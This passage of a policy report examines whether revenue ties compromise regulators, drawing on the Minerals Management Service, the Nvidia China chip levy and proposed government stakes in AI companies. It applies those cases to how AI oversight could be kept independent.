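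| California | Engineers' pay and stock | Over years, as people move | Mostly not, if the company still does business in California |
| Loudoun County | Servers | Over several years, as they age | Yes for new sites, and existing ones are already approved |

Of the three governments, Ireland is the most exposed to losing revenue from a few technology companies, and outside regulators most clearly found the local regulator too lenient there. This fits the theory that taxpayers who can easily move elsewhere have more influence, but three governments are too few to establish it, and the companies that benefited from the leniency in Ireland were not its largest taxpayers.

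Even a small chance that a large taxpayer will leave could worry a finance minister. Suppose a company pays €5 billion a year in tax and a regulator plans to fine it €1 billion. If the company left, the state would lose €50 billion over ten years, so the fine loses the state money on average if it raises the chance of departure by more than 2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so the minister may rely heavily on the company's own warnings. This calculation leaves out the fine's other benefits, such as preventing harm to the public, and it matters only if the minister can influence the regulator.

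The United States would be harder to leave than any of these three places. A developer that moved from California to Texas would change its state taxes but remain under federal law. Moving abroad would mean persuading thousands of engineers to emigrate, and the company would still want American customers. Changing only its legal address would achieve little, because federal tax law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent. The company could move its models and patents more easily than its staff, but it would owe American tax on their value. The federal government would therefore risk less than Ireland by resisting a developer's threat to leave.

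## The US Minerals Management Service: one agency that collected oil revenue and policed safety

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service, an agency in the US Interior Department, collected the oil industry's payments for offshore drilling and enforced the safety rules on its rigs. When a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010, the duty to collect revenue was probably only a small part of what went wrong, though many people blamed the combination of duties. Keeping AI oversight separate from the officials who tax AI developers may therefore not be enough to protect it.

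### Three jobs in one agency

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) after a commission found that the US Geological Survey could not manage oil royalties effectively, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, from the head of a watchdog group. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties (a share of the value of the oil they produced), approved drilling plans and inspected rigs.

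MMS collected roughly $23 billion in the 2008 fiscal year, when oil prices hit a record, and $10 billion in 2009. Its budget was about $330 million. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) counts 61 inspectors, 55 of whom covered more than 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. In 2009 the agency took in more than $160 million per inspector.

That was a lot of money for the agency, but even the 2008 total was less than 1 percent of federal revenue. Oil companies also paid corporate income tax, but the United States never relied on offshore drilling for revenue the way Ireland relies on Apple.

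### The blowout

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well, which lay under 5,000 feet of water, exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and almost five million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf over the next three months. In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama had appointed, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. Its report listed nine decisions that made the accident more likely, at least seven of which saved time. MMS had approved one of the nine, BP's plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed.

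The crew also misread a pressure test and missed the signs that the well was leaking. MMS did not require such a test, so an inspector would have had no standard for judging it.

The Commission held MMS partly responsible too. It concluded that political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often pushed the agency to favor production over safety. It also blamed a shortage of money and expertise, which reorganizing the agency would not fix.

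### Revenue or production?

An agency that collects royalties has a reason to avoid delays. If a safety rule delays a well that would produce $1 billion of oil a year, and the royalty is one-eighth, each month of delay postpones about $10 million in revenue.

Congress was willing to give up revenue to get more drilling. In 1995 it waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, which led to record lease sales in 1997 and 1998. The Treasury recovered some of the money because companies pay upfront for leases, but waiving royalties is an odd policy for a government that mainly wants revenue. In some of the leases, MMS then left out the price limit above which companies would have to pay royalties, so the waiver continued even when oil became expensive. The National Commission estimated that this mistake would cost tens of billions of dollars.

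Politicians seem to have wanted the oil more than the royalties. Christopher Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, counted the congressional hearings at which MMS employees testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of 77 hearings dealt substantially with the regulation of drilling. In the next 14 years only one of 41 did, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Voters were also shifting toward economic growth. In a March 2010 poll, people who put it ahead of the environment outnumbered the rest by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". *Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's blog post, argues that MMS hurried permits because members of Congress from the Gulf expected it to.

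Carrigan has also argued that if revenue collection had been undermining safety, congressional oversight would probably have exposed it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). This argument is weak, because Congress hardly ever asked about safety and so was unlikely to notice.

MMS tried to tighten its safety rules. Under several administrations it proposed that every company run a documented safety management system, but industry opposition delayed the rule until September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also wanted companies to report more data on accidents, but it dropped that plan when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that reporting would cost too much. These episodes come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture than anything about royalties does, because the industry set out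 to stop the rules and largely succeeded. Dividing MMS would not have changed the budget office's decision, since that office is outside the Interior Department.

### Too few inspectors, with too little training

MMS had the same duties in the Gulf and off the Pacific coast, but it inspected the two regions very differently.

| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Facilities | more than 3,000 | 23 |
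| Facilities per inspector | about 55 | about 5 |
| Unannounced inspections, percent of all inspections | under 3 | 92 |

The Pacific figures suggest that an agency that collects royalties can still inspect strictly if it has enough staff. But the comparison with the Gulf is imperfect. The government had held no lease sale off California since 1984, so there was less new drilling for strict inspections to delay. In the Gulf, Coast Guard security rules also required a day's notice before inspections of some platforms.

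The agency's staff had been shrinking for decades. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), by three senior Interior officials, cites a consultant's finding that staffing had fallen by 36 percent since 1983, while offshore oil production had nearly tripled. *Enforcement Measures*, an old page from the agency's website, lists 68 inspectors in the Gulf and 1,519 drilling inspections in fiscal 1994. In 2009, 55 inspectors carried out 561 drilling inspections. Inspections fell partly because there were fewer rigs, but many more of the remaining rigs worked in deep water, where the technology was harder to understand.

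Inspectors had no formal training program, and some told the board that they relied on company representatives to explain the equipment. MMS also borrowed many of its technical standards from the American Petroleum Institute. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* repeats the National Commission's criticism that the institute lobbied for more drilling while running the committees that developed those standards.

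The engineers who approved permits were overloaded too. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose by 71 percent between 2005 and 2009, and by 2010 the office was about two months behind. When one office refused a request, some companies called another. A fifth of the drilling permits approved in the Gulf region since 2005 included at least one exemption from the usual rules, sometimes without a proper justification.

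Michael Bromwich, who ran the agency that replaced MMS, complained of "serious deficiencies and errors" in the inspector general's report, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray* (2010). He objected that the inspector general had ignored recent reforms, but those came too late to affect how MMS worked before the disaster.

Even a well-trained inspector could do little to punish a company. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation per day, while a facility cost $500,000 to $1 million a day to operate. By law, MMS could raise the maximum only in line with consumer prices. In 2009 inspectors recorded 2,298 violations. The agency considered fines for 87 of them and collected $919,000 that year.

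### Gifts and old friends

The agency's best-known scandal involved its revenue staff. In 2008 the inspector general reported that employees who collected royalties in oil instead of cash accepted gifts from oil companies, and that two of them had sexual relationships with people in the industry. As The Regulatory Review points out, most of this happened in a revenue unit that worked separately from the safety offices, so it is weak evidence of how MMS inspected rigs.

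Safety inspectors had also accepted gifts. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where inspectors went to shooting contests at companies' expense. Two flew on a private plane to a college football game with an oil services manager. One inspector checked four of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. An inspector admitted in an e-mail to taking gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway".

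Many MMS inspectors had known the people they inspected since childhood, and inspectors in a separate safety agency would probably have come from the same towns. Stricter discipline did help, since gift-taking fell sharply after MMS fired a supervisor for taking gifts in January 2007.

### The breakup and the 2026 merger

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS in May 2010. By October 2011 the Office of Natural Resources Revenue was collecting the oil revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management was leasing the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement was policing safety.

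The National Commission sought stronger protection by asking Congress to create an independent safety agency by law, led by a technically qualified director serving a fixed term of five or six years. The agency would pay its engineers on a scale like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, and industry fees would fund it. Congress never passed such a law.

Carrigan found that the breakup changed little about how the staff worked together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Interior still struggled to identify the greatest risks and to hire, train and keep staff. GAO later noted that the bureaus had made little use of bonuses to attract petroleum engineers and inspectors.

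Salazar had created the new bureaus by order, so a later secretary could merge them the same way, and Doug Burgum did so on July 10, 2026. His order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, combines the leasing and safety bureaus but leaves the revenue office separate. It cites duplicate management and computer systems, and attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to companies' operational failures rather than to how MMS was organized. That is a fair account of the immediate causes, but the order omits the National Commission's finding that mixing the duties had weakened the agency.

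Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), sees the merger as a long-discussed attempt to improve efficiency, not a response to pressure from oil companies. Senior Democrats have asked GAO to investigate whether it will weaken oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). If the desire for production did more harm at MMS than the desire for revenue, Burgum has kept revenue collection separate but reunited safety enforcement with the more dangerous duty, promoting production. Staffing may matter more than either duty. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that both bureaus had already lost scores of employees.

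### Britain and Norway

Britain separated the duties two decades before the United States did. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain's Department of Energy both promoted oil production and inspected platforms for safety. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the department's inspections superficial and its inspectors too few and poorly trained. On his recommendation, the government transferred offshore safety in 1991 to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated factories.

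Britain also began requiring each operator to submit a "safety case", a detailed argument that it had identified the main dangers on its platform and could control them. Because this change came soon after the transfer, nobody can say how much of any later improvement came from moving the inspectors.

Norway kept both duties in one Petroleum Directorate until 2004, when it created a separate Petroleum Safety Authority. Even before the split, the directorate's safety side answered to a different ministry from the side that managed oil resources. In 2019 Norway's auditor general criticized the new authority for doing too little to make sure companies fixed the problems it found.

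Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died on the job more than four times as often per hour worked as those in European waters, according to the legal scholar Jacqueline Weaver. The National Commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. Differences in dependence on oil revenue cannot explain the gap, because Norway relies on that revenue far more than the United States does.

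### Which protections an AI regulator would need

Most governments already leave tax collection to a tax office and AI oversight to other officials. But if a legislature funded an AI regulator with a share of an AI tax, the regulator would have the same conflict of interest that people saw in MMS. A fee that covers the cost of testing a model would be safer, as long as the regulator kept the fee even when it rejected the model.

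Separating revenue collection from safety regulation cannot protect the regulator from a cabinet or legislature that wants the industry's money or growth. The White House stopped an accident-reporting plan for offshore drilling, and Congress kept fines low and rarely asked about safety. If AI developers paid even a few percent of federal revenue, politicians would have a much stronger financial reason to interfere than they had with offshore drilling.

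A regulator with its own statute, a secure income and a director on a fixed term would be harder to overrule, but only the legislature can grant all of these, and legislators' interest may not last. Carrigan found that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. By August, coverage had fallen most of the way back to its usual level. By the following March, the public favored economic growth over the environment slightly more than it had before the spill. Supporters of an independent AI regulator might have only a few months after an accident to get a law passed, so they would need a bill ready beforehand.

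## The US government's share of Nvidia's chip sales to China

In August 2025 the US government agreed to license the export of certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It had stopped the same exports four months earlier for security reasons. One worry about AI oversight is that a government will relax a safety rule because it earns money from the activity the rule restricts, and here the government relaxed a security rule and asked for money in the same summer. The money was probably not the main reason, and the government has received very little of it. But the government got around two legal bans on selling export permission, and the companies that were to pay accepted the arrangement.

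### From a halt to a percentage

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the United States has barred it from selling its best chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with those limits. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that the government stopped H20 sales too in April 2025, and that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock.

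In July, Nvidia and AMD said the US government would let them resume selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China. On August 11, President Trump confirmed that both companies would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. According to the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

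On December 8 Trump announced similar terms for the H200, but with a 25 percent government share. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure used in export rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, replaced its presumption of refusal for such exports to China with case-by-case review.

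By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August. Each had an American license for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

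By then China was restricting the trade more than the United States was. In January Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. The officials wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Two bans and a way around them

The US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied this ban to a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value. The government called it a user fee, but the Court held that it was a tax on exports because it depended on the cargo's value and not on how much the ship used the harbor. A charge of 15 percent of sales looks much more like a tax than the harbor charge did. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press that the payment was about as standard a tax as there is.

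The government's one possible defense was that most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and a chip that goes straight from there to China never leaves an American state. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also contains a narrower ban, which forbids the government from charging a fee to consider an export license application.

Nvidia treated the arrangement as unsettled. On August 27, 2025, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had indicated that it expected to receive 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports that the company also warned investors that such a request could lead to lawsuits. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to sue, but a lawsuit would have put their licenses at risk. A ban on selling licenses is hard to enforce when the companies best placed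 to challenge a sale would rather pay than lose the license.

For the H200, the government replaced the payment with an import tariff, which the Constitution allows. It did this through an export rule and a proclamation, both from January 2026. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), eases licensing only for chips exported from the United States, and only after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample. None of its nine conditions requires a payment. Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a foreign-made chip bound for China would presumably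 have to enter the United States for testing and so be subject to the tariff.

Suppose an H200 is worth $30,000. If Nvidia imports it for an American data center, it owes no tariff, because the proclamation exempts data centers, startups, research, repairs and most other domestic uses. If Nvidia imports the same chip for testing and then sends it to China, it owes $7,500. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules that out for these chips.

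The official purpose of the tariff is to protect national security by encouraging companies to make chips in the United States. But it exempts nearly every chip Americans use and falls mainly on chips that are about to be exported, which fits that purpose badly. The government also appears to have chosen the rate first, since Trump announced the 25 percent on December 8 and received the Commerce Secretary's report recommending it on December 22. An opponent could argue in court that the two documents together amount to a tax on exports. The government would answer that the tariff applies when a chip arrives, regardless of where it goes next, and that the laboratory tests have a separate purpose. It is hard to say who would win.

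### What the government expected and what it got

Kress said in August 2025 that H20 sales to China could reach $5 billion in the following quarter. Huang estimated the whole Chinese market at $50 billion for the year if Nvidia could offer competitive products. Nvidia later reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licenses.

| Sales to China | Rate, percent | Government's share | Percent of yearly federal revenue |
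|---|---|---|---|
| H20s actually sold under the August 2025 licenses: $60 million | 15 | $9 million | 0.0002 |
| H20s at $5 billion a quarter for a year | 15 | $3 billion | 0.06 |
| H200s: 100,000 for each of ten buyers, at $30,000 | 25 | $7.5 billion | 0.15 |
| Huang's estimate of the whole market: $50 billion | 25 | $12.5 billion | 0.25 |

Only the first row describes sales that happened, and it is not clear that Nvidia ever paid the $9 million. The tariff on H200s cannot have raised much either. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia still expected no data-center revenue from China when the first deliveries arrived there in August 2026. Nvidia's November forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter again assumed none from data-center computing in China (*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, secwatch.observer,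 2026).

The government would have gained from these sales without any special payment, because it taxes Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so $100 of extra sales brings in roughly $75 of profit. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the tax is almost $16, or somewhat less after a deduction for export income. The 15 percent deal would have raised about the same amount. If Nvidia absorbed a 25 percent tariff, the government would collect about $35 in tax and tariff combined.

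The halt on chip sales was therefore already reducing corporate tax revenue, by as much as $8 billion a year if the Chinese market was worth $50 billion a year. Two administrations accepted losses of this kind for the sake of security from 2022 onward, which is modest evidence that a government can restrict a profitable trade when the revenue is small relative to its budget.

### Did the money buy the licenses?

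One reason to think so is that Trump said he had asked for a percentage in exchange for the licenses and haggled over it. The government had promised the licenses in July but granted them only in August, the month of the deal. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it. The government also agreed in August to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Four months later, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a much stronger chip in return for a higher percentage. His stated reasons included American jobs, manufacturing and a benefit to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

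The order of events in July and August suggests otherwise. The 15 percent share became public weeks after Washington said it would license the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement on rare earth magnets. China refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths and had suspended exports in response to Trump's tariffs. The suspension hurt American carmakers and defense companies. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the payment was an add-on to a decision that came out of the trade talks.

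Other concessions from the same period support Wang's view because they brought in no special payment. In 2025 the United States eased its controls on chip design software and airplane parts as part of the talks. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its main list of restricted buyers since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne reports that the department had held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

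The government also passed up a lot of revenue. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more powerful than the H200 and would presumably sell for more. Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened version, but the January rule keeps the presumption of refusal for anything much stronger than the H200. For each chip model, the rule also limits exports to half the computing capacity that American customers have bought. A government that mainly wanted revenue would have had no reason to set that limit.

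Officials also gave an industrial reason for allowing the sales. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and Bessent did not want Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, to set the world's standard. These goals don't justify taxing the sales, because a 25 percent tariff makes Nvidia's chips more expensive relative to Huawei's. The payment makes more sense as an attempt to get something extra from sales that officials wanted to allow anyway.

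For the H20, then, trade considerations came before the payment. Even so, the Commerce Department might have withheld the licenses if Nvidia had refused to pay. The H200 is harder to judge because Trump announced the permission and the percentage together. He did so soon after agreeing to a trade truce with Xi Jinping in late October, so trade may explain this decision too, but there is less evidence for it.

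Lobbying is another possible explanation. Huang had campaigned against the controls for years and negotiated with Trump personally. But his lobbying would count as regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's test only if selling these chips harms the United States, which the two sides dispute.

Most specialists in export controls disliked the deal, whatever they thought had caused it. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thought political whim had replaced careful judgment about Chinese military power. Scissors compared risking security for tax revenue to cutting the defense budget. He also expected the arrangement not to last, which was partly right, because the government soon moved it to a firmer legal basis. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, predicted that a backlash would discourage any further weakening of the controls, but the H200 decision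 weakened them again less than four months later.

### Small sums and large ones

The payments are a fraction of a percent of federal revenue, too small for the government to depend on, so the case cannot show how a government would treat an industry that provided a tenth of its budget. It fits better with a different danger, that even a small payment helps a politician present a concession as a good deal for the public. In this case, the payment may have made the concession harder to defend. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that it would give the government a reason to grant more licenses. His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, objected that it put a price on security.

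The officials who decide on licenses have no money of their own at stake. Customs officers collect the tariff for the Treasury, so BIS is further removed from the revenue than the Minerals Management Service was from oil royalties. Kessler still pushed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

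The government has also tightened some export controls. In November 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions that people already expected Congress to examine the administration's record closely. The new rule costs the Treasury little in tariffs, because the 25 percent tariff doesn't apply to chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The rule may also steer some Chinese buyers toward H200s, which are subject to the tariff.

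If developers needed government approval to release powerful AI models, the government could be tempted to ask for a percentage of the sales. Congress could forbid that in advance, as it did for export licenses. The H200 tariff suggests that the ban would have to extend to taxes that fall almost entirely on approved products, whichever agency collects them. The law would also have to give someone other than the developer the right to sue, since a developer waiting for approval has little reason to complain about the payment.

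So far Congress has been the more likely check. Huang resigned in November 2026, but Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, are still investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licensing of them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

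## Government shareholdings in AI companies

The levy on Nvidia's chips gives the US government a cut of certain sales, whereas shares in an AI company would give it a claim on part of all the company's future earnings. Politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders took up the idea of government shareholdings in 2026. The corporate tax already gives the government a larger financial interest in AI than a small shareholding would. But shares would make that interest visible every day and tie it to particular companies, so officials might hesitate to regulate them.

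### From a promise about profits to offers of shares

The idea goes back at least to 2020, when Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in *The Windfall Clause* that AI developers promise, before anyone knew which would succeed, to give away part of any enormous future profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $2.4 trillion in a year would give away about $250 billion, and one that earned $100 billion would give nothing. Since today's developers would owe nothing for years, the promise gives governments little reason to protect them.

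OpenAI's version, which the company proposed in April 2026, would start sooner. It is a public wealth fund that the government would own on behalf of citizens. The fund would invest in AI developers and businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Deutscher also cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing donated shares with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. On June 5 Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies".

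The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company and wanted other American AI companies to give similar stakes. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

The US government already had experience owning shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants meant for chip factories. It has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) counts 30 announced federal investments of this kind, worth $26.7 billion, across several departments.

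On October 29, 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) puts Cohere's valuation at $36 billion, so the full investment would buy roughly 4 percent of the company if both figures are in Canadian dollars. In return, Cohere promised 1,000 new jobs. It also plans to invest $4 billion in research and infrastructure by the end of 2031.

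| Company or plan | Government's share | What the government pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10 percent | $8.9 billion, from existing grants | Completed in 2025 |
| OpenAI's offer | 5 percent | Nothing | Discussed, according to press reports in July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent of every large AI company | Nothing | Introduced in June 2026, no vote |
| Cohere | Roughly 4 percent at most | Up to $1.6 billion | Announced in October 2026 |

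A 10% fall in Cohere's value would cost Canada at most $160 million, too little to matter to its budget. Harming Cohere would matter more politically, because Carney presented the investment as a way to get "sovereign AI" that does not depend on foreign companies. Canada's AI minister stood beside him at the announcement. A government that has publicly chosen a national champion has a reason to treat it leniently even if it owns no shares.

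### Sanders's tax on half of every large AI company

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares instead of cash. Developers that are still losing money owe no income tax, but a tax in shares would immediately give the public a claim on their later profits. According to Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, the Senate bill took up their framework.

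That bill is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics. A company with a billion shares would have to issue another billion to the Treasury, so someone who owned 10 percent of it would then own 5 percent. If it later gave 10 million new shares to its engineers, it would owe the Treasury 10 million more. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, so that the public got half of Google's AI business, for example, but not of its other products.

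The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. The fund would own half of each company, and private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is about what the largest cloud companies were set to spend on data centers in 2026. In Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not profitable.

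The $7 trillion figure is also based on current share prices, which would probably fall if a public body gained half the votes and could put other goals above profit.

The bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Like Casar's token tax, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first. Even under a Democratic Congress, a new version would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

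### What a fall in the share price would cost

Suppose a government owns 5 percent of an AI developer worth $1.75 trillion, a stake worth $87.5 billion. A safety rule that cuts the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $8.75 billion, a one-time loss equal to about 0.2 percent of a year's federal revenue.

The 21 percent corporate tax already gives the government a similar claim on taxable profit, much like nonvoting shares. If the developer eventually pays the full rate on all its profits, shareholders keep 79 percent of them. A company worth $1.75 trillion to its shareholders would then be worth about $2.2 trillion before tax, and the government's claim about $465 billion.

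| Government's claim on the developer | Value | Loss if the company's value falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the shares | $87.5 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Corporate tax at 21 percent | About $465 billion | About $46.5 billion |
| 50 percent of the shares | $875 billion | $87.5 billion |

The government's claim on a developer's profits through the corporate tax is worth less in practice than the official rate suggests, because companies deduct the cost of data centers and can move profits abroad. But even at an effective tax rate of 5 percent, the claim would be worth slightly more than 5 percent of the shares. Anyone who thinks a 5 percent stake would corrupt regulators should therefore explain why the corporate tax has not already corrupted them.

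One answer is that a loss of tax revenue is harder to see than a loss on shares. A rule that reduces a company's future profits lowers tax receipts a little each year, and officials cannot tell how much of the drop the rule caused. A share price can fall within minutes of an announcement, and journalists can multiply the fall by the number of shares the government owns. A lower share price would also affect current plans, because a finance minister could sell the shares or borrow against them to pay for something this year. A developer that is losing money pays no tax on profits yet, but its shares already have a market price.

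Shares also give the government a reason to prefer one company to another. If a rule moves $100 billion of value from one developer to a competitor that pays tax at the same rate, the Treasury loses no corporate tax. But if the government owns 5 percent of the first developer and none of the second, its shares lose $5 billion in value. *Free Exchange*, an economics column, makes a related point in favor of taxes, which do not require governments to guess which companies will gain most from AI.

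Owning shares in a company would make a government less dependent on keeping the company's profits in the country than taxing it does. When a company moves its profits out of Ireland, the Irish treasury loses the tax. If the company had paid in shares, Ireland would still own them. A company's threat to leave would therefore put less pressure on a government that held its shares than on one that taxed it, although both would still lose money if the company became less profitable.

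### What ownership could give the public

A tax paid in shares does not raise the price of AI, so it avoids the main objection to taxing tokens or computing power. Existing owners pay it by giving up part of their companies. It also reaches tax-exempt organizations and companies that earn their money abroad, both of which the income tax often misses.

A tax paid in shares may discourage investment. Under Sanders's bill, a startup with $190 million in sales would lose half its shares once its sales grew by just over 5 percent. Its founders could avoid this by growing more slowly or splitting the company, though the bill counts companies under common control as one. Investors would also pay less for shares in young companies that expected to reach that level of sales. Korinek and Lockwood similarly reject open levies on wealth because owners would fear another one. Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge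 that predictions about investment are speculative, but think AI is lucrative enough to withstand the tax, which is more plausible at a low rate than at 50 percent.

Sanders cares at least as much about the votes. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose people to represent it on each company's board. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency. They could do so even when it reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

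Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so most of the commission's influence would come through these directors. With half the votes, the fund could fill up to about half of each board and block a merger. A government with 5 percent would have very little influence, and none if its shares were non-voting. OpenAI's reported offer would therefore give the public a share of the profits but almost no say in what the company does.

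Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect owners to get information directly and to act before harm occurs. A director may learn about a dangerous test result months before the public does. But directors normally have to keep such information confidential, and the bill bars the commission's public reports from revealing material non-public information about a company. The commission's members probably could not judge the result either, since only one of the seven would need experience with AI. A law requiring developers to show their test results to a qualified agency would provide the information more reliably, without the government needing to own shares.

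### When the regulator owns part of the industry

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doubts that the federal government can stay neutral toward companies it partly owns. He points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. An official who awarded a contract to OpenAI rather than a competitor would raise the value of the government's shares, and the competitor would have good reason to suspect favoritism even if the choice was fair.

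The government's stake in Intel has already made such suspicions unavoidable. Four weeks after the government took the stake, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, which pushed up their price. At the time, Nvidia needed government licenses to sell its chips in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no involvement in the deal, and there is no evidence that it did.

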